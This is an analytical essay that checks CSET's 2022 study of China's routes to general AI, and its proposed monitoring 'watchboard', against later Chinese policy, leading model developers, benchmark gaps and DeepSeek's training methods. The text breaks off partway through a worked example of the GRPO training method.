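# CSET's 2022 study of China's paths to general AI, compared with what followed

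## What did the 2022 study examine, and what did it claim?

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2022) surveyed thirty Chinese organisations working toward "general" artificial intelligence, meaning broadly capable software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET is a research organisation that opened in 2019 and studies how AI, advanced computing and biotechnology affect security. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was previously the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources (materials anyone can legally obtain, such as websites, journals and news reports). He wrote the study with Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist in Chinese science and technology; Daniel Chou, a data scientist; and Brian Fleeger.

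CSET's 2022 study examined who in China was taking what steps toward general AI. It also called for someone in the United States to keep monitoring that work, and half of the study is a design for doing so.

### The 2017 plan

The starting point was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" but acknowledged that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

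Hannas and colleagues took the idea of a first-mover advantage very seriously. If AI can help design better AI, the leading country pulls further ahead with each round of improvement, and latecomers may never catch up.

The plan's commitment to general AI is less clear than CSET suggests. CSET wrote that the plan lays the groundwork for general AI, citing a phrase at the end of the entry on big data in a boxed list of eight areas of basic theory. CSET's translation refers to "general artificial intelligence" models and theories, but the DigiChina translators rendered the same Chinese words as "common AI". Brain-inspired intelligence and human-machine hybrid intelligence have a firmer place in the plan, since each has its own entry in the list and is mentioned among the breakthroughs due by 2030.

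### General AI and the routes to it

Broadly capable AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in English. Hannas and colleagues avoided this term where they could. They argued that it ties the goal to the human mind, including emotion, consciousness and morality, which a machine doesn't need to solve problems across many fields. An analyst who looks only for human-like machines may also overlook programmes with other aims. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", so it describes AI that is general without referring to a human-like "general intelligence". Hannas and colleagues used the same word order in English.

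General AI, as the study defines it, may be less capable than a person, about as capable, or more so. The study uses the term as a synonym for "advanced AI", and its example of the trend toward general AI is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It is therefore much easier to show that China is pursuing general AI than that it is pursuing AGI. The distinction did not last. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, a July 2023 follow-up, treats the two terms as equivalents, and Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, defined AGI in the ordinary way, by comparison with human skill.

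From the technical literature Hannas and colleagues drew at least five routes to general AI:

1. Write learning algorithms that reproduce intelligent behaviour without copying the organ behind it. This is mainstream machine learning.
2. Reverse-engineer a brain, on the assumption that intelligence will follow from the structure.
3. Run algorithms fast enough to repeat, in compressed form, the search that natural selection carried out over evolutionary history.
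4. Drop the human model, and count any newly designed system as intelligent if it can achieve a wide range of goals.
5. Join person and machine through a brain-computer interface, so that the two together reach human goals or surpass them.

The study reduced these to three areas for its survey, because most Chinese AI scientists divide the field that way and state programmes have done so since 2016. It had no separate list for evolutionary brute force.

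The computational area depends on large amounts of data and computing power. Its best-known product is the large language model, a type of neural network. Engineers train it on vast quantities of text to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. People often describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

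Brain-inspired AI borrows from the structure or workings of biological brains. Some teams build networks of spiking neurons, artificial cells that fire in brief pulses as real ones do. Others map the brain's wiring, a field called connectomics, and a few hope to eventually emulate a whole brain in software. CSET's 2022 study conceded that the label is loose. It covers accurate mathematical models of real brain processes, but also ordinary algorithms that some researchers call brain-inspired because their successes resemble what brains do, or simply because intelligence began in brains.

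A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer, through sensors outside the skull or electrodes inside it. Most are used in medicine. Hannas and colleagues included them in a study of general AI because some Chinese scientists hope to use them to extend healthy minds or to merge human and machine thinking. They grouped these interfaces with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, because Chinese teams were testing the chips as parts of the interface.

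### The thirty organisations

| Computational approaches | Brain-inspired research | Brain-computer interfaces and neuromorphic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Research | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua University BCI Lab |
| Alibaba's DAMO Academy | State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Neuroscience and Learning, Beijing Normal University | Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research, Tsinghua University |
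| Tencent AI Lab | Chinese Institute for Brain Research | NeuraMatrix |
| Huawei | State Key Laboratory of Brain and Cognitive Science | Brain Science and Brain-like Research Center, Tianjin University |
| JD Research Institute | Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) | Institute of Brain-inspired Circuits and Systems, Fudan University |
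| Pengcheng Lab | Institute of Science and Technology for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, Fudan University | Ruijin Hospital BCI and Neuromodulation Center, Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Horizon Robotics | Center for Brain-like Computing and Machine Intelligence, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Frontier Science Center for Brain and Brain-Machine Integration, Zhejiang University |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-inspired Intelligence | Center for Brain Computer Interfaces and Brain Information Processing, South China University of Technology |
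| CAS Institute of Automation | National Engineering Laboratory for Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology and Application | Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute |
| Bohai University | HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics | CAS Institute of Automation |

The thirty entries cover twenty-nine organisations, because the CAS Institute of Automation appears twice. They vary widely. Alibaba's research academy announced a model with ten trillion parameters in late 2021 and called it the world's largest. BIGAI, a state institute under Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, was planning for a thousand researchers and favoured methods that need little data. Bohai University, a provincial institution, seems to be listed because of one staff member, Liu Kai, who runs China's annual AGI conference.

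The brain-inspired list includes the CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, an umbrella for 39 research institutions. It had set up a research park in Shanghai with a budget of 1.5 billion dollars, where scientists use cloned monkeys to keep differences between animals from affecting the results. The list also includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although its best-known product was Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to GPT-3. The authors explained that they had put organisations with several lines of work under whichever category seemed most descriptive.

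One notable interface group was NeuraMatrix, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Hannas and colleagues described its work as China's first attempt at an implantable device, and its stated aim was to augment healthy people. Zhejiang University helped produce the "Darwin Mouse", a neuromorphic computer with 792 chips that can emulate about 120 million spiking neurons, roughly the number in a mouse's brain.

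The study selected organisations for their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declared intent, using Chinese internet sources that its authors judged reliable. It gave no scores or weights, so nobody else could rerun the selection. The list left out the Chinese laboratories of multinationals such as Microsoft and Intel, and the study did not call it exhaustive. Much of the evidence of intent is the organisations' own publicity. For example, a Horizon Robotics job advertisement gave the company's mission as building AGI, and Tencent's developers described their game-playing program as a "seed" of general AI. Such claims are easy to make, and a method that relies on them tends to miss organisations that don't advertise their ambitions. The study also could not have included DeepSeek, which started in 2023.

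CSET built a larger database of people and institutions around the thirty. It added speakers at international and Chinese AGI conferences since 2009, scientists whose email addresses confirmed that they worked at brain-inspired AI institutes, and researchers whose papers turned up in keyword searches of Chinese journals. It had also compiled lists of research grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation.

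### The watchboard

The database was to support an ongoing warning system called a watchboard. The idea comes from intelligence work, where analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an event and then look for them. For the watchboard, analysts would turn the signs into Chinese and English search terms. Software would periodically search for these terms in the project's database, a large collection of scholarly papers, the web, and news feeds. A match would produce an alert, and a person who reads Chinese would judge whether it mattered.

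One reason the study gave for gathering good data on Chinese AI was that it would make false alarms less likely. Its example was the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans armed against a Soviet lead that did not exist. The study also expressed doubt that China would ever admit foreign safety inspectors.

The study's authors first drew up three lists. The first covers general activity, including researchers who disappear from view, new buildings, concentrations of computing power and increased breeding of laboratory primates. The second covers research topics, such as mind uploading and the problem of controlling advanced AI. The third is a bilingual glossary for the searches, which they expected to settle at 100 to 200 terms.

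The glossary has entries for "brain in a vat", "mind uploading" and "singularity", but none for "large language model", "pre-trained model" or "transformer" (the network design behind GPT-3), although the study's descriptions of Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei mention many such models. A few entries would not have worked as intended. The Chinese given for "architecture search", a technique for designing neural networks, uses the word for buildings, and "relative strength index" is a stock-trading measure with the same initials as recursive self-improvement. The authors called the lists a first attempt and asked experts to improve them.

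They reported two trials, one as a success and one as a failure. The success was at Xiamen University, in south-east China. Hugo de Garis, an AGI researcher, had run an artificial-brain project there until about 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects had dropped it. Searches in 2021 found a reinvigorated AI institute, a professor who spoke of solving a "key to AGI", and papers written jointly with staff at Tencent (93), Huawei (46), Baidu (24), the CAS Institute of Automation (16) and Alibaba (11). Papers on AGI themes had dipped only briefly after de Garis left. This evidence is only suggestive. They acknowledged that joint papers prove only that people collaborate, and that they had found no "hot" AGI programme at the university. They called that "a distinction without a difference", which is generous to their own method, because the watchboard was meant to find such programmes.

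CSET's researchers had overlooked signs of AI research in Wuhan, an inland city of universities and heavy industry. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese institutions by their AI papers in Chinese-language journals, and were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management second for 2020, with 1,249 papers. Two more Wuhan universities were in the top twenty. The researchers then recalled two grants to brain-mapping scientists in the city, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, which they had set aside as outliers because the average grant was about $115,000. In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and the CAS Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there.

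The grants and the platform are better evidence than the paper count. The same school had ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers, so its output was not a sign of anything new. A count of all AI papers is also weak evidence of who is working on general AI.

To run the system properly, Hannas and colleagues asked for a team of about eleven, mostly linguists. They offered their methods to any non-commercial American or allied body that would take them on, but none seems to have done so. They reused their indicators for the 2023 follow-up, but CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes that work as a "one-shot" effort in search of lasting institutional sponsorship. Some monitoring continued. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that they were tracking threats from Chinese AI at CSET. In May 2025, after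 DeepSeek's rise, Hannas and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for following China's progress. That December, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, again urged governments to step up their monitoring.

### Claims and disclaimers

Seven of the claims that Hannas and colleagues made in 2022 are definite enough to compare with later events, though some only just.

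1. Chinese institutions are pursuing general AI in earnest, and the state backs them. The support for this includes public funding, the official standing of BIGAI, and thirteen occasions between 2018 and 2020 on which President Xi Jinping spoke up for AI.
2. The thirty organisations are among the top ones engaged in this work.
3. Large, data-hungry models receive most of the money and attention, but research is shifting toward systems that apply what they have learned to new problems and need less data. The two halves of that shift need not go together, since a model can become more versatile by consuming more data.
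4. BIGAI will lead to clones, "first in Shanghai then the provinces". This is the study's plainest prediction, and it has no date. The endnote attached to it points to the Wuhan platform, which other organisations had already announced a year before publication.
5. Wuhan is emerging as a centre for advanced AI.
6. Chinese leadership in AI by 2030 is "a serious prospect". In the original sentence it is China's *intent* to lead that is the serious prospect, so the authors may have meant only that the ambition is sincere and will have consequences.
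7. China's "second mover advantage", its skill at spotting foreign inventions and putting them to use quickly, is a cause for concern in itself. The authors left this to their last paragraph and admitted that they had not stressed it enough.

The authors wrote that they were not trying to measure progress at this stage. Directly after the sentence about 2030, they added that they were not addressing how capable China would be relative to other nations. They gave no probabilities. The study therefore contains no forecast of how close Chinese models would come to American ones, or when, and nobody can fairly judge it right or wrong on that point. The authors neither ruled out human-level AI nor treated it as especially likely, and they thought nobody knew how, where or when advanced AI would arrive. They also acknowledged that they might have overlooked a transformative development, in a provincial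 laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

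## Did the study identify the aims and the organisations that mattered?

Hannas and colleagues were right about the aims, though they had set themselves an easy test. They did less well on organisations. Their thirty entries include two of the seven companies that now lead China's work on large models, but omit three others that already existed at the time.

### The 2023 paper count

In 2022 the evidence of intent was mostly publicity. CSET's 2023 follow-up used papers from 2018 to 2022 to examine what Chinese scientists were researching. Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown, joined Hannas, Chang and Chou for this study. They assumed that work on known weaknesses of AI, such as poor common sense and an inability to carry skills from one task to another, was work toward AGI. They drew a dozen topics from these weaknesses and searched for them in journal databases and on the web,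 in Chinese and English.

CSET's researchers did much of the sorting by hand. They removed neuroscience papers with little AI in them and thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars, then scored the rest. A paper received two points for an expert's approval and one each for a well-ranked journal, a national funder, frequent citation and frequent downloading. For any paper with three points or more, they searched for other work by the same people. After further rounds of searching and pruning, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 people at 370 Chinese institutions. Peking University came first with 153 papers, followed by the CAS Institute of Automation with 152 and Tsinghua University with 139.

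CSET's team concluded that Chinese claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. They also searched a set of 850 papers for twenty organisations from the 2022 study and found seventeen, with an average of 25.2 papers each against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. They took this as support for their earlier choices, but the test was partly circular because they had found some of the papers by searching for scientists named in earlier CSET research and by reading the websites of AI institutes. Organisations that CSET already knew about were therefore likely to appear often.

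The count also has no denominator, so it cannot show what share of Chinese AI research aims at general capability, or whether that share is higher than in other countries. Several of the twelve topics, including perception and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), are ordinary machine learning, and a similar search would surely find many papers from Canada or Germany. CSET's team acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce their selection, which rested on expert opinion, and that countries do not publish all their strategic research.

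The paper count is therefore decent evidence that many Chinese academics work on these problems, but a poor guide to who would build the strongest systems. The twelve most prolific institutions are all universities or research institutes. Large language models fell under one of the twelve topics, but the team did not focus on them specifically, even though the follow-up came out eight months after ChatGPT.

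### Does Beijing want AGI?

Papers can't establish what the government wants, but officials have used the term general AI more often since 2022. In October 2022 BIGAI became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of general AI.

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, collected many more examples in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for new paths to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, in measures on general AI that also covered shared computing power and open training data. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition with more than 300 teams. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided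 AGI into subfields. Johnson concluded that AGI had become an explicit goal of national policy, and that the Party treats frontier research and everyday deployment as two parts of the same strategy.

The local measures are Johnson's best evidence. The argument about national policy relies much more on inference. Johnson read a 2018 speech by Xi as presupposing AGI, but acknowledged that Xi did not use the term. Johnson also held that the "AI+" policy of August 2025 in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernisation. But the targets in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The passage on models calls for new architectures and more efficient training but does not mention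 general AI.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution takes the opposite view. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, not for AGI. The month before, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan had described Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. On a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

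Chan's case rests on what national programmes fund and how much companies spend. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the gap is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese start-ups have less capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware would also encourage efficiency and practical applications. Chan accepts that constraints explain part of the pattern. An essay in American Affairs warned against assuming they explain all of it, since the Chinese state may sincerely prefer to spread AI widely.

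A large central programme to build AGI would be strong evidence that China is pursuing it, but nobody has pointed to one. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". It concludes that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, because there was no "moonshot" and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. The Believer's best point was that DeepSeek's rise had brought more high-level meetings and policy signals. The forum post *Comprehensive up to date resources* quotes ChinaTalk's conclusion at length.

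Another signal came in March 2026, when China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) described it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johnson would presumably say the 2017 plan came first, but that depends on reading its disputed phrase on big data as a reference to AGI. The new wording is clearer, but it takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out. Most commentary on the plan stressed other things. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* listed the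 spread of practical applications first among its takeaways.

So AGI is now an aim of Chinese policy, but a minor one. Chan's flat denial is slightly too strong, and Johnson claims a good deal more than the national documents support.

Company leaders speak more plainly about AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, announced in April 2023 that it would set up a separate research organisation to explore AGI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has repeated that aim in interviews. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, described a route in which a model acts on the world and learns from the results. The same article criticised Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese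 laboratory pursuing AGI. Such statements attract investors and recruits, so they should be treated with some caution, but these companies have also spent heavily on large models.

The study's first claim, that China was pursuing general AI, holds whichever side is right about Beijing's aims. General AI, as Hannas and colleagues use the term, may fall short of human ability. It would include capable agents working across the economy, which is roughly what Chan thinks Beijing wants.

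### The organisations, checked both ways

The claim about organisations is easier to test. Today's developers of large models would most naturally appear on the computational list, one of the study's three.

| Entry in the 2022 computational list | Standing in large models |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's DAMO Academy | Alibaba is a leading developer, through the Qwen models of its cloud division |
| Tencent AI Lab | Tencent is a leading developer, with its Hunyuan models |
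| Baidu Research | Baidu released an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT in March 2023, then lost ground to newer companies |
| Huawei | Makes the Pangu models, but matters more as a supplier of AI chips |
| JD Research Institute | JD has models for retail and logistics; not a leader |
| Pengcheng Lab | State laboratory with large computers and its own models; not a leader |
| CAS Institute of Automation | Continues the Zidong Taichu series of research models; not a leader |
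| BIGAI | State research on agents that learn from little data; not a major developer of language models |
| Horizon Robotics | Makes chips and driving software for cars |
| Bohai University | No large model of note |

Two of the ten entries are leaders, and Baidu and Huawei still have some importance. Huawei's importance is hard to see from models alone. According to Chan, Chinese-made chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of those sales.

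Another way to check the study is to start with the companies that lead now and see whether it identified them. In its *China Bulletin* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, counts Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the leading laboratories. Lists of the leaders usually also include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

| Developer | Did it exist in July 2022? | Did the study list it? |
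|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No; High-Flyer founded it in July 2023 | No, and High-Flyer was absent too |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba did; the first Qwen models came out in 2023 | Yes, as DAMO Academy, with its M6 model |
| Moonshot | No; it dates from 2023 | No |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Yes, since 2019 | No, though the study named its founder, Tang Jie |
| ByteDance | Yes, since 2012 | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, since late 2021 | No |
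| Tencent | Yes, since 1998 | Yes |

DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet, so Hannas and colleagues could not have listed them. They included two of the five companies that did exist. Alibaba was a good choice, and they chose it for the right reason. They described its M6 as a large model on the way to general AI, and Zhou Jingren, the Alibaba scientist they cited on that point, went on to run the laboratory that makes Qwen.

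Of the organisations the study missed, Zhipu is the one that better research could most easily have identified. The study named Tang Jie as one of the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a strong proponent of AGI, but it classed the academy under brain-inspired research. Tang led the academy's Wudao project and had also helped to found Zhipu as a spin-off from Tsinghua. In 2021 Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua and the academy introduced GLM, the design from which Zhipu developed its models. One of those colleagues, Tang's former student Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot two years later. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor who had worked on the academy's language models, co-founded another model company, ModelBest, in 2022. Tang and Liu kept their university posts and worked in several places at once, but much of the know-how in China's new model companies passed through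 the academy.

Hannas and colleagues did trace spin-offs elsewhere, recording the company that sells Tsinghua's Tianjic brain-inspired chip and a brain-interface business that a Shanghai professor had set up with a video game company. The same check on Tang would have led them to Zhipu.

CSET's researchers also looked for smaller companies that claimed to be working on AGI, and named Cyntek, Galaxy Eye and IVFuture in an endnote. None of the three has become a major developer. In the same endnote, the researchers suggested that SenseTime, a computer-vision company, might be on the path to general AI. Yan Junjie had left a senior post there months earlier to start MiniMax. The researchers left out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without giving a reason, although it had run an AI laboratory since 2016. Perhaps ByteDance had said too little about general AI in public.

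Hannas and colleagues listed thirty institutions as the top ones working on three routes to general AI, and two thirds of the entries belong to the two routes that do not involve language models. The list's poor score on language models therefore does not refute their claim, but it does make the list a poor guide to the companies that would matter most within three years.

### Could the watchboard have found High-Flyer?

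High-Flyer is a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades by computer. Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, founded it with fellow alumni in the mid-2010s. The fund set up an AI subsidiary in 2019 and then built two computing clusters. The first, Fire-Flyer 1, had about 1,100 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2 followed in 2021, cost about 1 billion yuan, and grew to about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The fund publicised both projects, although the figure of 10,000 chips became widely known only in 2023.

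Of the study's three indicators that bear on this case, only "concentrations of compute resources" fits, and it fits very well. In May 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors, and High-Flyer was the only one that wasn't a technology giant. "Concentrations (movements) of known actors" does not fit, because Liang was unknown in AI research and preferred to hire recent graduates. "Expressions of intent" does not fit either, because High-Flyer presented itself as an investment firm with an interest in deep learning and did not announce its AGI plans until nine months after the study came out.

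An analyst looking for large clusters could therefore have flagged High-Flyer by July 2022 as unusual and worth a brief inquiry, but the watchboard as designed would probably have missed it. Its glossary has no term for graphics processors or computing clusters. It does include "parameter" and "predictive modeling", but these would match the website of almost any fund of this kind, so they wouldn't help an analyst pick out High-Flyer. The database drew on known institutes, AGI conferences and journal papers, where a private fund that hired young engineers and kept its results for trading would hardly appear. The press was not much help either, since Chinese financial reporters were writing about High-Flyer's returns and its public apology for heavy losses in December 2021.

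Even if High-Flyer's computing cluster had been flagged, its trading business would have been a plausible explanation, because trading firms have obvious uses for fast computers. Nobody outside the fund could have predicted DeepSeek from the hardware. But a list of the largest private clusters in China would have been short, and High-Flyer would have been the most unusual entry.

### The state's part in DeepSeek

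Hannas and colleagues addressed state or private control only briefly, calling state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous" and referring readers to their other work for the evidence. Zhipu fits that description. In March 2025 alone, it took money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

DeepSeek did not fit this pattern well, at least in its early years. High-Flyer paid for it, and Liang told 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists wanted quicker returns than basic research could offer. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025.

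Officials paid more attention to Liang as his company succeeded. He attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and the following month he was among a group of entrepreneurs who met Xi. Chinese leaders have since pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to USCC, but have not put the same pressure on them over training methods. The government may next seek control over releases. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, but Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

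DeepSeek fits the description "ubiquitous" if the word means that every important AI company in China ends up dealing with officials, though that would be true of most large industries in a one-party state. If it means that the state picks or pays for the developers that matter, DeepSeek is a clear counterexample. This stronger reading is also risky for anyone running a watchboard, because analysts who expect to find the state behind every serious project will spend their time on institutes, grants and official plans.

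## How close did Chinese models come to the frontier, and by what route?

In 2026 the best Chinese language models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese companies have come that close with far less computing power. They used published methods, original work and, to a disputed extent, the outputs of American models.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April and a stronger reasoning version in July. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. These are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run them, while most leading American models are closed.

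Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

| Chinese model | Score | American model of about the same date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139 | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 143 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145 | xAI Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145 | Google Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 154 |
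| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 145 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 152 |

The scores have margins of error of roughly two to five points, so the last three Chinese models are effectively tied. Chinese scores hardly changed in the second half of 2025, while American scores rose by several points. Chinese models did not steadily catch up after R1, though more companies were reaching its level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking.

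DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations considered it probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did about as well on most public benchmarks. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4. By December Moonshot also had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Amazon's new open-weight model on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). American models still led in November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its combined index.

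### How far behind?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary partly because they measure different things. Some measure the lag in months, which is the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. Others measure the difference in scores between the best models on each side today. If an American company has just made a big jump, the difference in scores can be large while the lag is still short.

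Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so seven months is worth about eight points. Another Epoch AI comparison was between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries, although the best open-weight models are Chinese. It put the best open-weight models eight points but only four months behind closed ones in early 2026, which is possible if the frontier was moving unusually fast in that period.

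CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. It used benchmark results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

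The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 varied widely by test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 90 and 96. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where they scored 44 and 78, and on a set of hard hacking challenges, where they scored 32 and 71.

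From the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, CAISI calculated that V4 was about two months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's results. Developers can also tune models to well-known public tests, which they can't do with private ones. CAISI's own estimate of eight months is therefore the better one for V4.

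Kimi K3's results showed a similar contrast. The commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In tests of breaking into software, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that K3 did better than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models.

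The Stanford AI Index gives a much smaller gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). The comparison uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Percentages are a poor way to express gaps in Arena ratings because the scale's zero is arbitrary. With ratings near 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so voters prefer the American answer roughly 56 times in 100. Arena ratings are a fair guide to what people like in everyday use, but a poor guide to whether a model can finish a difficult task.

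### How DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for any one token (a word or part of a word). Most of the parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model calculates how well the token matches each expert and sends it to the few that match best, as well as to shared experts that process every token. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many parameters are used, so V3 can store a great deal without a matching increase in computation.

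This design, called a mixture of experts, was already well known. Models that use it tend to overuse a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Engineers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which can make the model less accurate. DeepSeek's engineers instead slightly lowered an overloaded expert's chance of selection after each step and raised it for an underused one. The adjustment affects which experts the model picks, but not how much weight it gives their output. The engineers also stored many numbers at lower precision and arranged the work so that chips could compute and exchange data at the same time.

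DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and trial runs. High-Flyer had spent more than twenty times as much on its second computing cluster alone. The figure is a useful measure of efficiency, but building V3 from scratch would have cost more.

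### Training R1-Zero by trial and error

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by training the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. A program gave each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a further reward for following the required format.

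For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, GRPO, scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The example below uses four answers and ignores the reward for format.

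| Rewards for the four answers | Average | Standard deviation | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
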